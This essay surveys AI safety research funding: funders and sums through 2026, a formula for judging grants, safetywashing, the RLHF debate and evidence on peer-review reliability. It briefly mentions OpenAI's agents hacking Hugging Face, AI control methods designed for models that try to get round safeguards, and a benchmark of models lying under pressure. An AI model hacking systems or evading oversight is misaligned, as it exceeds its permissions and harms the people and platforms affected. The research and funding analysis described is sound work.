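# How to fund AI safety research well, and whether it belongs inside AI companies

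## Who pays for AI safety research and who does it

AI safety research aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies all pay for it, and the sums have grown quickly. The largest philanthropic funder expects to commit about six times as much in 2026 as it did in 2024. Every funder has to decide which projects to back, how to check their results, and whether the work belongs inside the companies that build the most powerful systems. Those decisions depend on what others already fund, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

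### Safety, alignment and capabilities

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) separates capability research, which extends what AI can do, from safety research, which builds knowledge that reduces later hazard. Finding a way to train a model to write longer working programs is capability research, while measuring whether the same model could help an amateur break into a hospital's network is a kind of safety research called evaluation. Safety research also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, and robustness, the work of keeping a model's behaviour sound when its inputs are strange or hostile.

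Alignment research is the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. For example, OpenAI said in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that its researchers have trained AI agents to report their own misbehaviour.

These labels describe a project's purpose, which can differ from its effects. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly as alignment work. In this method, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the preferred ones. Companies now use it to make commercial chatbots useful. Any total for "safety spending" therefore depends on which projects the person counting includes.

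Frontier AI companies train the most capable general AI models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades nine leading developers on safety: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek.

### Where the researchers work

Safety researchers work in AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Company staff can often study the newest models before anyone else. University researchers work in ordinary research groups and in a few dedicated centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell directs. Among the nonprofits, Redwood Research develops methods of AI control, which are safeguards designed to work even if a model tries to get round them. Its chief scientist also helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,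 in July 2026. The best-known government institutes are Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both test advanced models.

Independent research here means safety research by people whose employer does not sell frontier AI models. A university professor who runs a project on company money still counts as independent, and companies do offer such money. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform for small public grants, Google DeepMind joined several other funders in a 2026 call worth up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers in 2023. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five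 years. Governments fund independent research too. AI Forge, a joint programme of two American science agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on interpretability, control and robustness.

### What companies spend on their own research

Frontier AI companies don't disclose most of what they spend on internal safety research. Anthropic gave no figure for it even in the draft prospectus for its public share sale, which Reuters reviewed in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Anthropic did tell investors that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people.

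Outsiders have tried to count the safety staff at AI companies. When the companies declined to give the columnist Parmy Olson any numbers, she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Her count, published in March 2026 and included in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, was 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. The search probably missed people whose public profiles don't mention safety, but it also included temporary fellows and outsiders who had reported bugs for a reward. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none of them offered a better one. Anthropic objected that its count of 119 left out many people whose day job is reducing risk.

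Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week at one company and uses the company's own definition of safety work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reported from the public filing in October. If the July week was typical, spending on safety compute in that half-year was less than 6% of this total, or about $540 million, and perhaps far less, because much of the computing serves customers. This figure excludes salaries.

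Coefficient Giving is the field's largest philanthropic funder, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) complains that people the CEO was trying to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at big AI companies. If each of Glass.ai's 373 people cost an employer just $1 million a year, the payroll would be $373 million, slightly more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. The $1 million figure is a guess, but the example shows that a small share of a company's staff can account for a large share of the field's money.

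Publications are a weaker guide to how much safety research a company does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by topic, and found the safety share falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. As the paper concedes, this method gives a product announcement the same weight as a year's research, so a company that starts publicising its products more will appear to have cut its safety work.

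### What outside funders give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder outside the companies. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Its staff usually look for projects to fund instead of waiting for applications. The organisation reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

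Not all of that pays for research. The total covers technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training programmes, events and help for people changing careers. The technical AI safety team alone gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, according to the chief executive's letter. Manifund arrived at a third figure for 2025, $409 million, by adding up two of the funder's public grant lists. Those lists categorise grants differently, change as staff add or reclassify grants, and leave out some of the biggest awards. Because the three figures count different grants, comparing the $46 million for 2024 with the $409 million for 2025 would wrongly suggest that giving grew ninefold in a year. Giving roughly doubled on the broad count and more than tripled on the technical team's count.

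The next largest funders, again from Manifund and as of 1 November 2026, are much smaller:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate; the foundation has published no list of its AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target in hiring materials that Longview has since removed |
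| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A stated maximum, which covers other causes too |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | A goal; it had raised over $60 million by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants that its main 2026 round recommended |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | The organisers' forecast for their first round |

Manifund expects the funders on its list to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than half of it from Coefficient Giving. Some of this money is counted twice because one funder on the list sometimes gives through another, but Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture much.

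The table has more rows than there are independent sources of money. Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Coefficient Giving, also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Most of the rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and both men are backing Lightcone Commons. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, so most of the money in its row is other people's. A project that several of these funders have turned down may have had fewer independent chances of funding than it had rejections.

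### Pledges, commitments and payments

Reports of "funding" often mix pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is a public promise to spend. Funders usually use "commitment" to mean an approved grant to a particular recipient. Payment comes later, sometimes by years.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged far more than it has paid out. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI cited an initial $25 billion from the foundation for two areas, health and "AI resilience", which includes AI safety. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within twelve months. By late September, according to press coverage that Manifund collected, it had approved grant agreements worth over $750 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million. It is unknown how much of this went to AI safety. In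 June the foundation described more than $130 million of AI resilience grants as close to final, but by 1 November it had not published the list.

Coefficient Giving's yearly totals are commitments, and some of its recent grants run for several years. It recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Some of the billion dollars for 2026 will therefore reach researchers in later years. Commitments are still the right measure for judging whether a field is short of money, because they show what the funder has already decided to support, but a grantee planning next year's salaries needs the payment schedule.

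### From one donor to many

Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, and for years it was almost the only large funder. It paid mostly for research centres and for training newcomers. In 2017 it also gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Many of the projects it funded started small. For example, the programme now called MATS, which trains AI safety researchers in cohorts of around 100, began with a $250,000 grant in 2019 and had five fellows in its first cohort. Relying on one main donor left the field exposed to that donor's blind spots, and researchers who disagreed with Open Philanthropy's priorities had few other sources of funding.

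For a few months in 2022, AI safety research seemed to have a second large donor. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February, and by August it had given about $19 million to named AI safety recipients and perhaps $32 million in all. Redwood Research alone received $6.6 million. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, promised grants stopped, and the managers of the bankruptcy sought money back from some recipients. Governments began funding the field in 2023. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute and later its AI Security Institute, the United States set up its own institute, and Canada and Australia followed.

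Most of the growth in funding in 2026 has come from private sources. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Its leaders give two main reasons for the increase. They think AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and they want organisations to be ready for a wave of new donations. People in the field expect much of that money to come from wealth held in AI company shares. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Small grants have multiplied as well. According to Manifund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 27 tiny grants before 2026 and 1,276 grants, worth $9.15 million, by 1 November.

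### Whether government money overtook philanthropy

A 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history seems to contradict this account. Its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The disagreement comes from what the dataset counts as government money and what it counts as philanthropy.

For government funding, the compiler counts the budgets of national institutes as grants. Britain's institute is listed at about $159 million, most of it the taskforce's £100 million, Canada's at $36.5 million and Australia's at nearly $20 million. Much of the money in these budgets pays civil servants, buys computing power and covers the testing of companies' models. This is spending on safety, and some of it pays for research, but university groups and nonprofits cannot apply for most of it.

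The dataset's yearly totals for Open Philanthropy stop at 2024, before its giving grew sharply. It includes some individual grants from later years, but too few to make up for the missing totals. It records about $335 million in grants from all funders, including governments, between 2024 and mid-2026, while Coefficient Giving reports $351 million for 2025 alone.

The compiler may well be right about 2023, when the British taskforce's budget arrived all at once. But the conclusion does not hold in 2025 and 2026, at least for money that outside researchers can receive. Britain's Alignment Project, a pooled government-led fund for alignment research, has a little over £27 million, and some of that comes from companies and philanthropists.

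Nobody has a complete record of who funds AI safety research. Manifund leaves governments out of its funder table. It has also built a much wider database, Trace, which covered $2.8 billion of funding across more than 4,500 grants at its launch in August 2026, according to *Announcing Trace*, and $3.5 billion by 1 November. But Manifund warns on the *Trace* site that AI assigned most of the labels describing each grant's purpose, and that the totals for funders who do not report are its own best guesses.

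## What makes a grant a misallocation

A grant is a misallocation if the funder had a better use for the money when it decided, given what it knew or could easily have found out. A grant that produces nothing isn't necessarily a misallocation, because most research fails. A successful project can also be a misallocation. If a funder pays for a safety test that an AI company was about to build for its own customers, the grant changes almost nothing, even if the test works perfectly.

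Counting successes is a poor way to judge a funder. A funder that backs ten unrelated projects, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 65% chance of at least one success and should expect about nine failures. To tell bad luck from bad judgement, a reviewer has to read what the staff wrote when they made the grants: how likely they thought success was, what they would have funded instead, and whether they had asked who else might pay.

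### A formula for comparing projects

A simple formula helps to compare projects that cost the same:

value = p × V × (1 − d) − c

Here p is the chance that the project succeeds, V is the value of success, and d is the chance that others would do the work anyway. The term (1 − d) is additionality, the share of a grant's result that would not have happened without it. The last term, c, is the harm from capability spillover, the advance in AI capabilities that a safety project causes as a side effect. V and c can be in any unit, as long as it is the same one.

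A project that is less likely to work can be the better grant. Suppose two projects both have V = 100 and c = 0. The first is an evaluation that several organisations already want to build. It has a good chance of working (p = 0.30), but someone else would probably do it (d = 0.80), so its value is 100 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 6. The second is an odd theoretical idea that will probably fail (p = 0.10), but hardly anyone else would pursue it (d = 0.10), so its value is 100 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 9.

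The hardest number to estimate is usually d, because applicants have a reason to keep quiet about other offers and funders rarely publish what they have turned down. In the example, the two projects tie if the first one's d is 0.70, and below that the first is the better grant. A funder who estimates d at 0.80 will therefore pick the wrong project if that estimate is even slightly more than 0.10 too high.

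Finding out d before choosing a project sometimes raises the expected value of a grant. Suppose the first project's d is equally likely to be 0.50 or 0.90. Its value is then either 15 or 3, which averages to 9, the same as for the second project. If the funder found out d first, it would choose the first project at 0.50 and the second at 0.90, for an average of 12. In this example, a few calls to other funders would raise the expected value of the grant by a third.

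Using averages overstates expected value when good ideas attract other funders, as they often do. For example, an idea might be equally likely to be strong (p = 0.50, d = 0.90) or weak (p = 0.10, d = 0.30). Putting the average p of 0.30 and the average d of 0.60 into the formula gives a value of 12. Calculating each case separately gives 5 and 7, so the true expected value is 6.

Five common errors each distort a different part of this calculation:

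| Error | What goes wrong | The sign |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for work that would have happened anyway | d is higher than the funder assumed | Applicants it rejects do the same project with other money, or a company soon publishes the same result |
| Paying for capabilities under a safety label | V is low and c is high | A bigger model with no added safety work scores just as well on the project's measure of success |
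| Choosing tractable problems over important ones | p is high but V is low | Papers appear regularly, but nobody can name the failure they would help prevent |
| Rejecting good unusual projects | The funder sees the low p and overlooks the low d | Nothing in the list of grants shows it; the evidence is among the rejections |
| Putting too much on one research approach | The projects tend to fail together | A single discovery would make most of the grants useless |

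Companies have commercial reasons to do some safety work themselves, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers. An outside funder is therefore most likely to pay for work that would have happened anyway when the topic is close to companies' products. The risk is lower on topics that companies neglect.

### Capability research under a safety label

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the second error. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The paper argues that if models score better on a safety test merely by becoming more capable, a better score is no evidence of safety research.

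They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on its results on 12 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results that best captured how the models differed, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

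For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything under 40% as low. Some of their results, with every test scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
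| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

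"Safetywashing" found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability. The choice of measure could matter more than the topic. For example, a well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with plain accuracy because it also improves when a model answers more questions correctly. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%. A grantee who improved the Brier score by training a bigger model could report a safety gain without making the model better at judging its own reliability.

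A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway as models grow, which is a claim about d, not about the property's importance. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, as stated in the paper. The figure can mean little on its own. For example, the weapons benchmark measures dangerous knowledge and reverses the score, so a strong negative correlation was almost inevitable.

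Comparing finished models has another problem. Companies that train bigger models may also do more safety training, so some of the correlation may reflect real safety work. A researcher can avoid this by testing one model before and after applying a technique. Ren and colleagues accept that this helps but argue that the norms for doing so are weak. They note that Google DeepMind reported one half of a bias test as a safety result, although the test's designers had included that half only for comparison.

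The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, and it leaves out interpretability and other areas that had no established benchmarks. It also suggests that researchers relabel capability work to win grants, but it examined no grant applications, so it shows that relabelling would be easy but not how often it happens. Later work took up the study's call for better tests. MASK, a 2025 benchmark that Ren also worked on, separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model contradicts its own earlier answers when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. More capable models scored higher on accuracy in MASK but were no more honest.

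A funder can use the method without accepting every figure. It can ask applicants to show that their technique improves safety in a fixed model, and to show how much of the same gain a larger model would achieve without the technique.

### The nanotechnology precedent

People who worry about relabelling often cite the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that President Clinton announced in January 2000. In the usual story, Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous as tiny machines that could build products molecule by molecule. The government put up money for that vision, and then chemists and materials scientists got the money by calling their existing work nanotechnology. Drexler himself made a similar complaint in 2004.

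This is only partly right. Drexler's project did get very little of the money, and plenty of older research did take the new name. But building Drexler's machines was never the programme's official aim. In his launch speech, Clinton promised stronger materials, denser data storage and earlier detection of tumours, and the official definition covered most research on structures smaller than about 100 nanometres. The relabelling was also open. Clinton proposed raising federal nanotechnology spending from about $270 million a year, which funded research that agencies already supported, to nearly $500 million.

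Scientists also had reasons other than self-interest for not pursuing Drexler's project. In 2006 a National Research Council committee reviewed the feasibility of the manufacturing he proposed and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well it would work. The committee recommended funding experiments that could test the idea.

The initiative is therefore a better precedent for a funder defining a field broadly than for money being diverted from its original aim. When the definition is broad, established researchers will fit it without having to change what they do. A call for "AI safety" proposals has the same weakness if it would exclude hardly any machine learning project.

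### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains models for the same quality that MT-Bench measures. Safety researchers have argued for years over whether developing it was good alignment research or mainly helped companies sell chatbots.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023) defended his RLHF work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. Several more ambitious proposals also reuse parts of RLHF. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He guessed that his work had made powerful AI arrive perhaps a few days sooner, and he expected that others would have developed the method once it mattered commercially.

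In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that published the essay, guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that human feedback explained most of its success. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the easy access and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well.

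Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it had seemed once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano then estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Both estimates are guesses about the effect of the whole product, so human feedback accounts for only part of it.

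The available evidence couldn't settle the question. Christiano cited comparisons in which an OpenAI model trained with full reinforcement learning was only modestly better than an earlier one trained on highly rated examples, but OpenAI might have changed other things between the two. Habryka's example of a product trained without human feedback was Microsoft's first Bing chatbot, which behaved so erratically that he called it commercially unviable. His example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just used the simpler method badly.

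One critic in the comments argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed the method anyway, and that its spillover made it harmful if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner can matter a great deal, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefit. He is right on both points. The formula treats d as a question of whether others would do the work, but a grant often changes when the work gets done. If a safety method arrives two years early, researchers have two more years to find its flaws, and companies have two more years to profit from it. Similarly, c should include only the spillover that the grant adds, since anyone else who did the work would have caused spillover too.

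The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen makes a broader objection in *ASI existential risk* (2025). He argues that alignment makes AI systems acceptable to customers, governments and the media, which attracts money and speeds up the arrival of systems that could help someone build a catastrophic weapon. This danger would remain even if each company controlled its models perfectly, because armies and criminals could use the same techniques to build models without the safeguards. On his view, c grows as alignment research succeeds. He would rather support governance and defences outside the companies, though he admits he has no complete plan.

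Nielsen's conclusion depends on faster development doing more harm than better-behaved systems do good, but he estimates neither effect. Christiano's defence is also limited, since he wrote that work on human feedback is not automatically good for safety and needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Even with hindsight, two well-informed people gave estimates of ChatGPT's effect that differed several-fold, so a funder shouldn't expect to predict c precisely. It can still ask whether a company would want the result for its products. If one would, d and c are probably both high, and the project needs a larger safety benefit to justify the grant.

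### Easy problems and important ones

Even a project with no spillover can be a poor choice if it solves the wrong problem. John Wentworth claims in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field's work is like this. He compares alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth's explanation is selection, which doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. He imagines two newcomers. Alice spends months on how to extract a model's knowledge even when its sensors or overseers can be fooled. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate and soon has small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. His output is easy to see, but its effect on humanity's chances of survival is very hard to measure. If this happens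 across hundreds of researchers, most of the field will end up doing whatever produces visible results.

He adds that company leaders will tend to adopt whichever theory of AI risk lets them keep building, and that individual researchers avoid problems they don't know how to start on. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD and letting them form a community separate from the existing field.

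Wentworth's critics made several good replies. One later reviewer on the forum argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible choice to prioritise tractable problems, and that he was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical background of researchers in the MATS training programme. The researcher Leo Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. Gao also recalled that many academics once dismissed early language models as superficial. Those models became a step towards far more capable systems, so work that looks shallow can still lead to progress.

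Under the formula, a project with p = 0.60 and V = 5 is worth as much as one with p = 0.03 and V = 100, if d and c are equal. Choosing the tractable problem is therefore a mistake only if its solution is worth too little, which is what the two sides disagree about. Wentworth assumes here that it is worth too little and refers readers to other essays, including one by Nate Soares. Soares argues that an AI system's abilities may suddenly extend to new situations while its alignment does not, and that most current research neglects this. Anyone who rejects that prediction has much less reason to think the field is working on the wrong problems.

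Wentworth's account of the incentives is more convincing than his judgment of the research. A funder that renews grants based on publications will keep Bob and lose Alice, whether or not debate is a good idea. Yet Alice had learned that a promising route seemed blocked, which is useful to know. A funder could pay her to write down why, and it could ask Bob which simplifying assumptions he plans to drop next.

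### Unusual projects and crowded approaches

Rejecting a good unusual project is the hardest of the five errors to detect, partly because reviewers' mistakes can go unchecked. Following up on rejected applicants after a few years would mostly find projects that succeeded with someone else's money, and rejecting those may have done little harm because other funders were available. The more harmful rejections are of projects that nobody else funded, which usually leave no results to find. A funder that wants to know how often it makes this mistake has to fund a few projects that it would normally reject.

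Putting too much money on one approach is also easy to miss, because each grant can look sensible when judged separately. If the ten projects from earlier, each with a 10% chance of success, are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If they all depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, it is only 10%. The average number of successes is one in both cases, but if a single good solution would be enough, the funder with unrelated projects is far more likely to get it.

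Experts don't agree closely enough to justify betting on a single approach. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024. Their favourite directions were governance research, tests of models' outward behaviour, and interpretability. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. There was no consensus on the field's mistakes. Some named too much abstract theory, and others named support for the leading AI companies. The small sample included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, so it probably understates the disagreement.

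Concentrating grants in one area can still be worthwhile. Researchers on related projects share tools and catch each other's errors, and ten isolated people may achieve less than one good team. The danger is that the projects share an assumption the funder hasn't noticed. For example, if most of the funder's grants study the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, those grants could all lose their value if developers moved to models that reason without words.

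## How well reviewers pick projects, and how results are checked

Most public funders judge a project's chances of success by asking other researchers to read the application, a method called peer review. The best evidence on how well this works comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Economists have followed more than 137,000 of its grants, far more than anyone has recorded in AI safety. An AI safety funder therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from medicine and decide how much of it applies.

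### Ordinary grant review, step by step

*How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes* describes the NIH's two-stage process for reviewing applications. Many other funders use a similar process.

1. Staff assign each application to a few researchers in the field, usually three. These reviewers consider the importance of the question, the applicant, the originality of the idea, the method and the working environment.
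2. Each reviewer scores the application from 1 (best) to 9 before the panel meets.
3. The panel sets the weakest applications aside and discusses the rest. Every eligible member then gives a final score, and the NIH averages them.
4. Staff rank the application against others that the same panel judged that year. The rank is a percentile, and a low one is good.
5. An advisory council compares the proposals with the agency's priorities. The agency then funds roughly in order of rank until the money runs out.

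In 2013 the NIH funded 14% of applications. At that rate, a panel has to separate excellent applications from good ones, which is much harder than spotting bad ones.

### Whether reviewers agree

For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found that one reviewer's score for an application did not help predict another's. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer was consistent in turning weaknesses into a score, but reviewers differed in how they did it.

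All 25 applications in that study had already won NIH funding, so they were probably close in quality. The study therefore can't show that peer review is arbitrary, though people have since cited it as proof. In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) looked at 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. They measured inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. It was 0.34 for a single reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the better-scoring two-thirds of applications, the estimate fell to zero.

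Reviewers can tell strong applications from weak ones, but they struggle to rank the strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Pier's result therefore describes the decisions that funders find hardest fairly well, but it is a poor description of peer review as a whole.

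Discussion brings reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but it doesn't make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement before and after panel meetings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between different panels was −0.05. Final scores alone don't show how much reviewers disagreed at first, so a funder should also keep the scores they gave before the meeting.

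The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders, in subjects from the humanities to mathematics. It found a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29 for one reviewer, lower than in the NIH sample. Most of the disagreement came from how a particular reviewer read a particular application. Removing every reviewer's personal tendency to score high or low would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. Hesselberg and colleagues therefore expect clearer criteria and structured forms to help more than retraining reviewers, but they expect even those gains to be small.

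Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly 15% more, although the researchers had predicted they would agree more. Experts may notice real difficulties that generalists miss, or funders may send them the hardest cases.

### How many reviewers a funder needs

Averaging several reviewers' opinions cancels out some of their disagreement. The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that runs experiments on how Britain funds research, found that reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine (*A year in metascience*, 2025).

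A formula from psychology, the Spearman–Brown formula, predicts nearly the same rise. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of n reviewers has reliability

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With three reviewers and R = 0.4, the formula gives 0.4 = 3r / (1 + 2r), so r is about 0.18. With nine reviewers, that r gives R = 1.64 / 2.45, or about 0.67, close to the 0.7 that the unit observed.

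Reliability is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two separate panels of the same size. If scores follow a bell curve and each panel picks the best fifth of the applications, that correlation determines how many of their choices will match:

| Reviewers per panel | Reliability | Share of one panel's picks that a second panel would also pick |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | About 38% |
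| 9 | 0.67 | About 54% |
| Choosing at random | 0 | 20% |

Even with nine reviewers, almost half of the winners would have lost with a different panel. Each added reviewer helps less than the one before. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 14 reviewers at the British rate. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14. Few funders can find that many for every application. Erosheva and colleagues count 0.6 or higher as good, so part of the disagreement over whether peer review is reliable is about which threshold to use.

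The British data came from a trial of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. This supplies many reviewers cheaply, and it cut about three months from the decision, making it 53–65% faster than usual. In the unit's survey, 84% of applicants agreed that reviewing had widened their knowledge of the field. However, Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that 66.2% of respondents disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their own application. It also reports that the trial covered a single funding call. The government has nevertheless decided to extend the method to all the national research councils, according to RoRI's *UK Government boosts investment in metascience*.

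None of these figures measures accuracy. The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes, and averaging does not remove mistakes they share. Nine of the academics who once dismissed early language models as superficial would have agreed closely. Suppose that half of the variance reviewers' scores share reflects a project's quality and the other half reflects an unrelated prejudice. The average score of an unlimited number of reviewers would then have a correlation of only about 0.71 with quality, even though it would be perfectly reliable. A funder that rewards agreement may also be choosing reviewers who think alike, which is a bad way to find the unusual projects that other funders miss.

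### Whether scores predict results

Testing reviewers' accuracy requires following grants for years to see which did well. Li and Agha (2015), whose paper Science in the Classroom reprints in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, did this for 137,215 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2008. They looked only at funded applications because funding itself helps researchers publish, so comparing winners with losers would have mixed the effect of the money with the skill of the reviewers.

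Grants with review scores about ten percentile points worse led to 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers and 14% fewer patents. These differences hold among applicants with similar publication records, career stages, earlier grants and institutions, so reviewers weren't simply rewarding famous names. The relationship between scores and results was strongest among the very best scores.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in results. When a grant from the more-cited half was compared with one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score only about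 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

The two papers differ mostly in emphasis. In Fang's data, each percentile point went with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a ten-point gap went with about 96 fewer. But in Li and Agha's sample, the average grant received 291 citations, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 574. A difference of 96 in the average is valuable to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in predicting how a single grant will turn out. A small AI safety funder making 20 grants a year is closer to the second situation.

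Neither study had data on what happened to the applications that the NIH rejected, so neither can show how often reviewers turn down excellent work. But about 1% of Li and Agha's grants had percentiles worse than 50, which means that staff had overruled the panel to fund them, and these grants did better than their scores would suggest. NIH staff chose them individually, so they aren't a fair sample of rejected projects, but they are some evidence for letting a programme officer, an employee who finds and recommends grants, occasionally rescue a poorly scored application.

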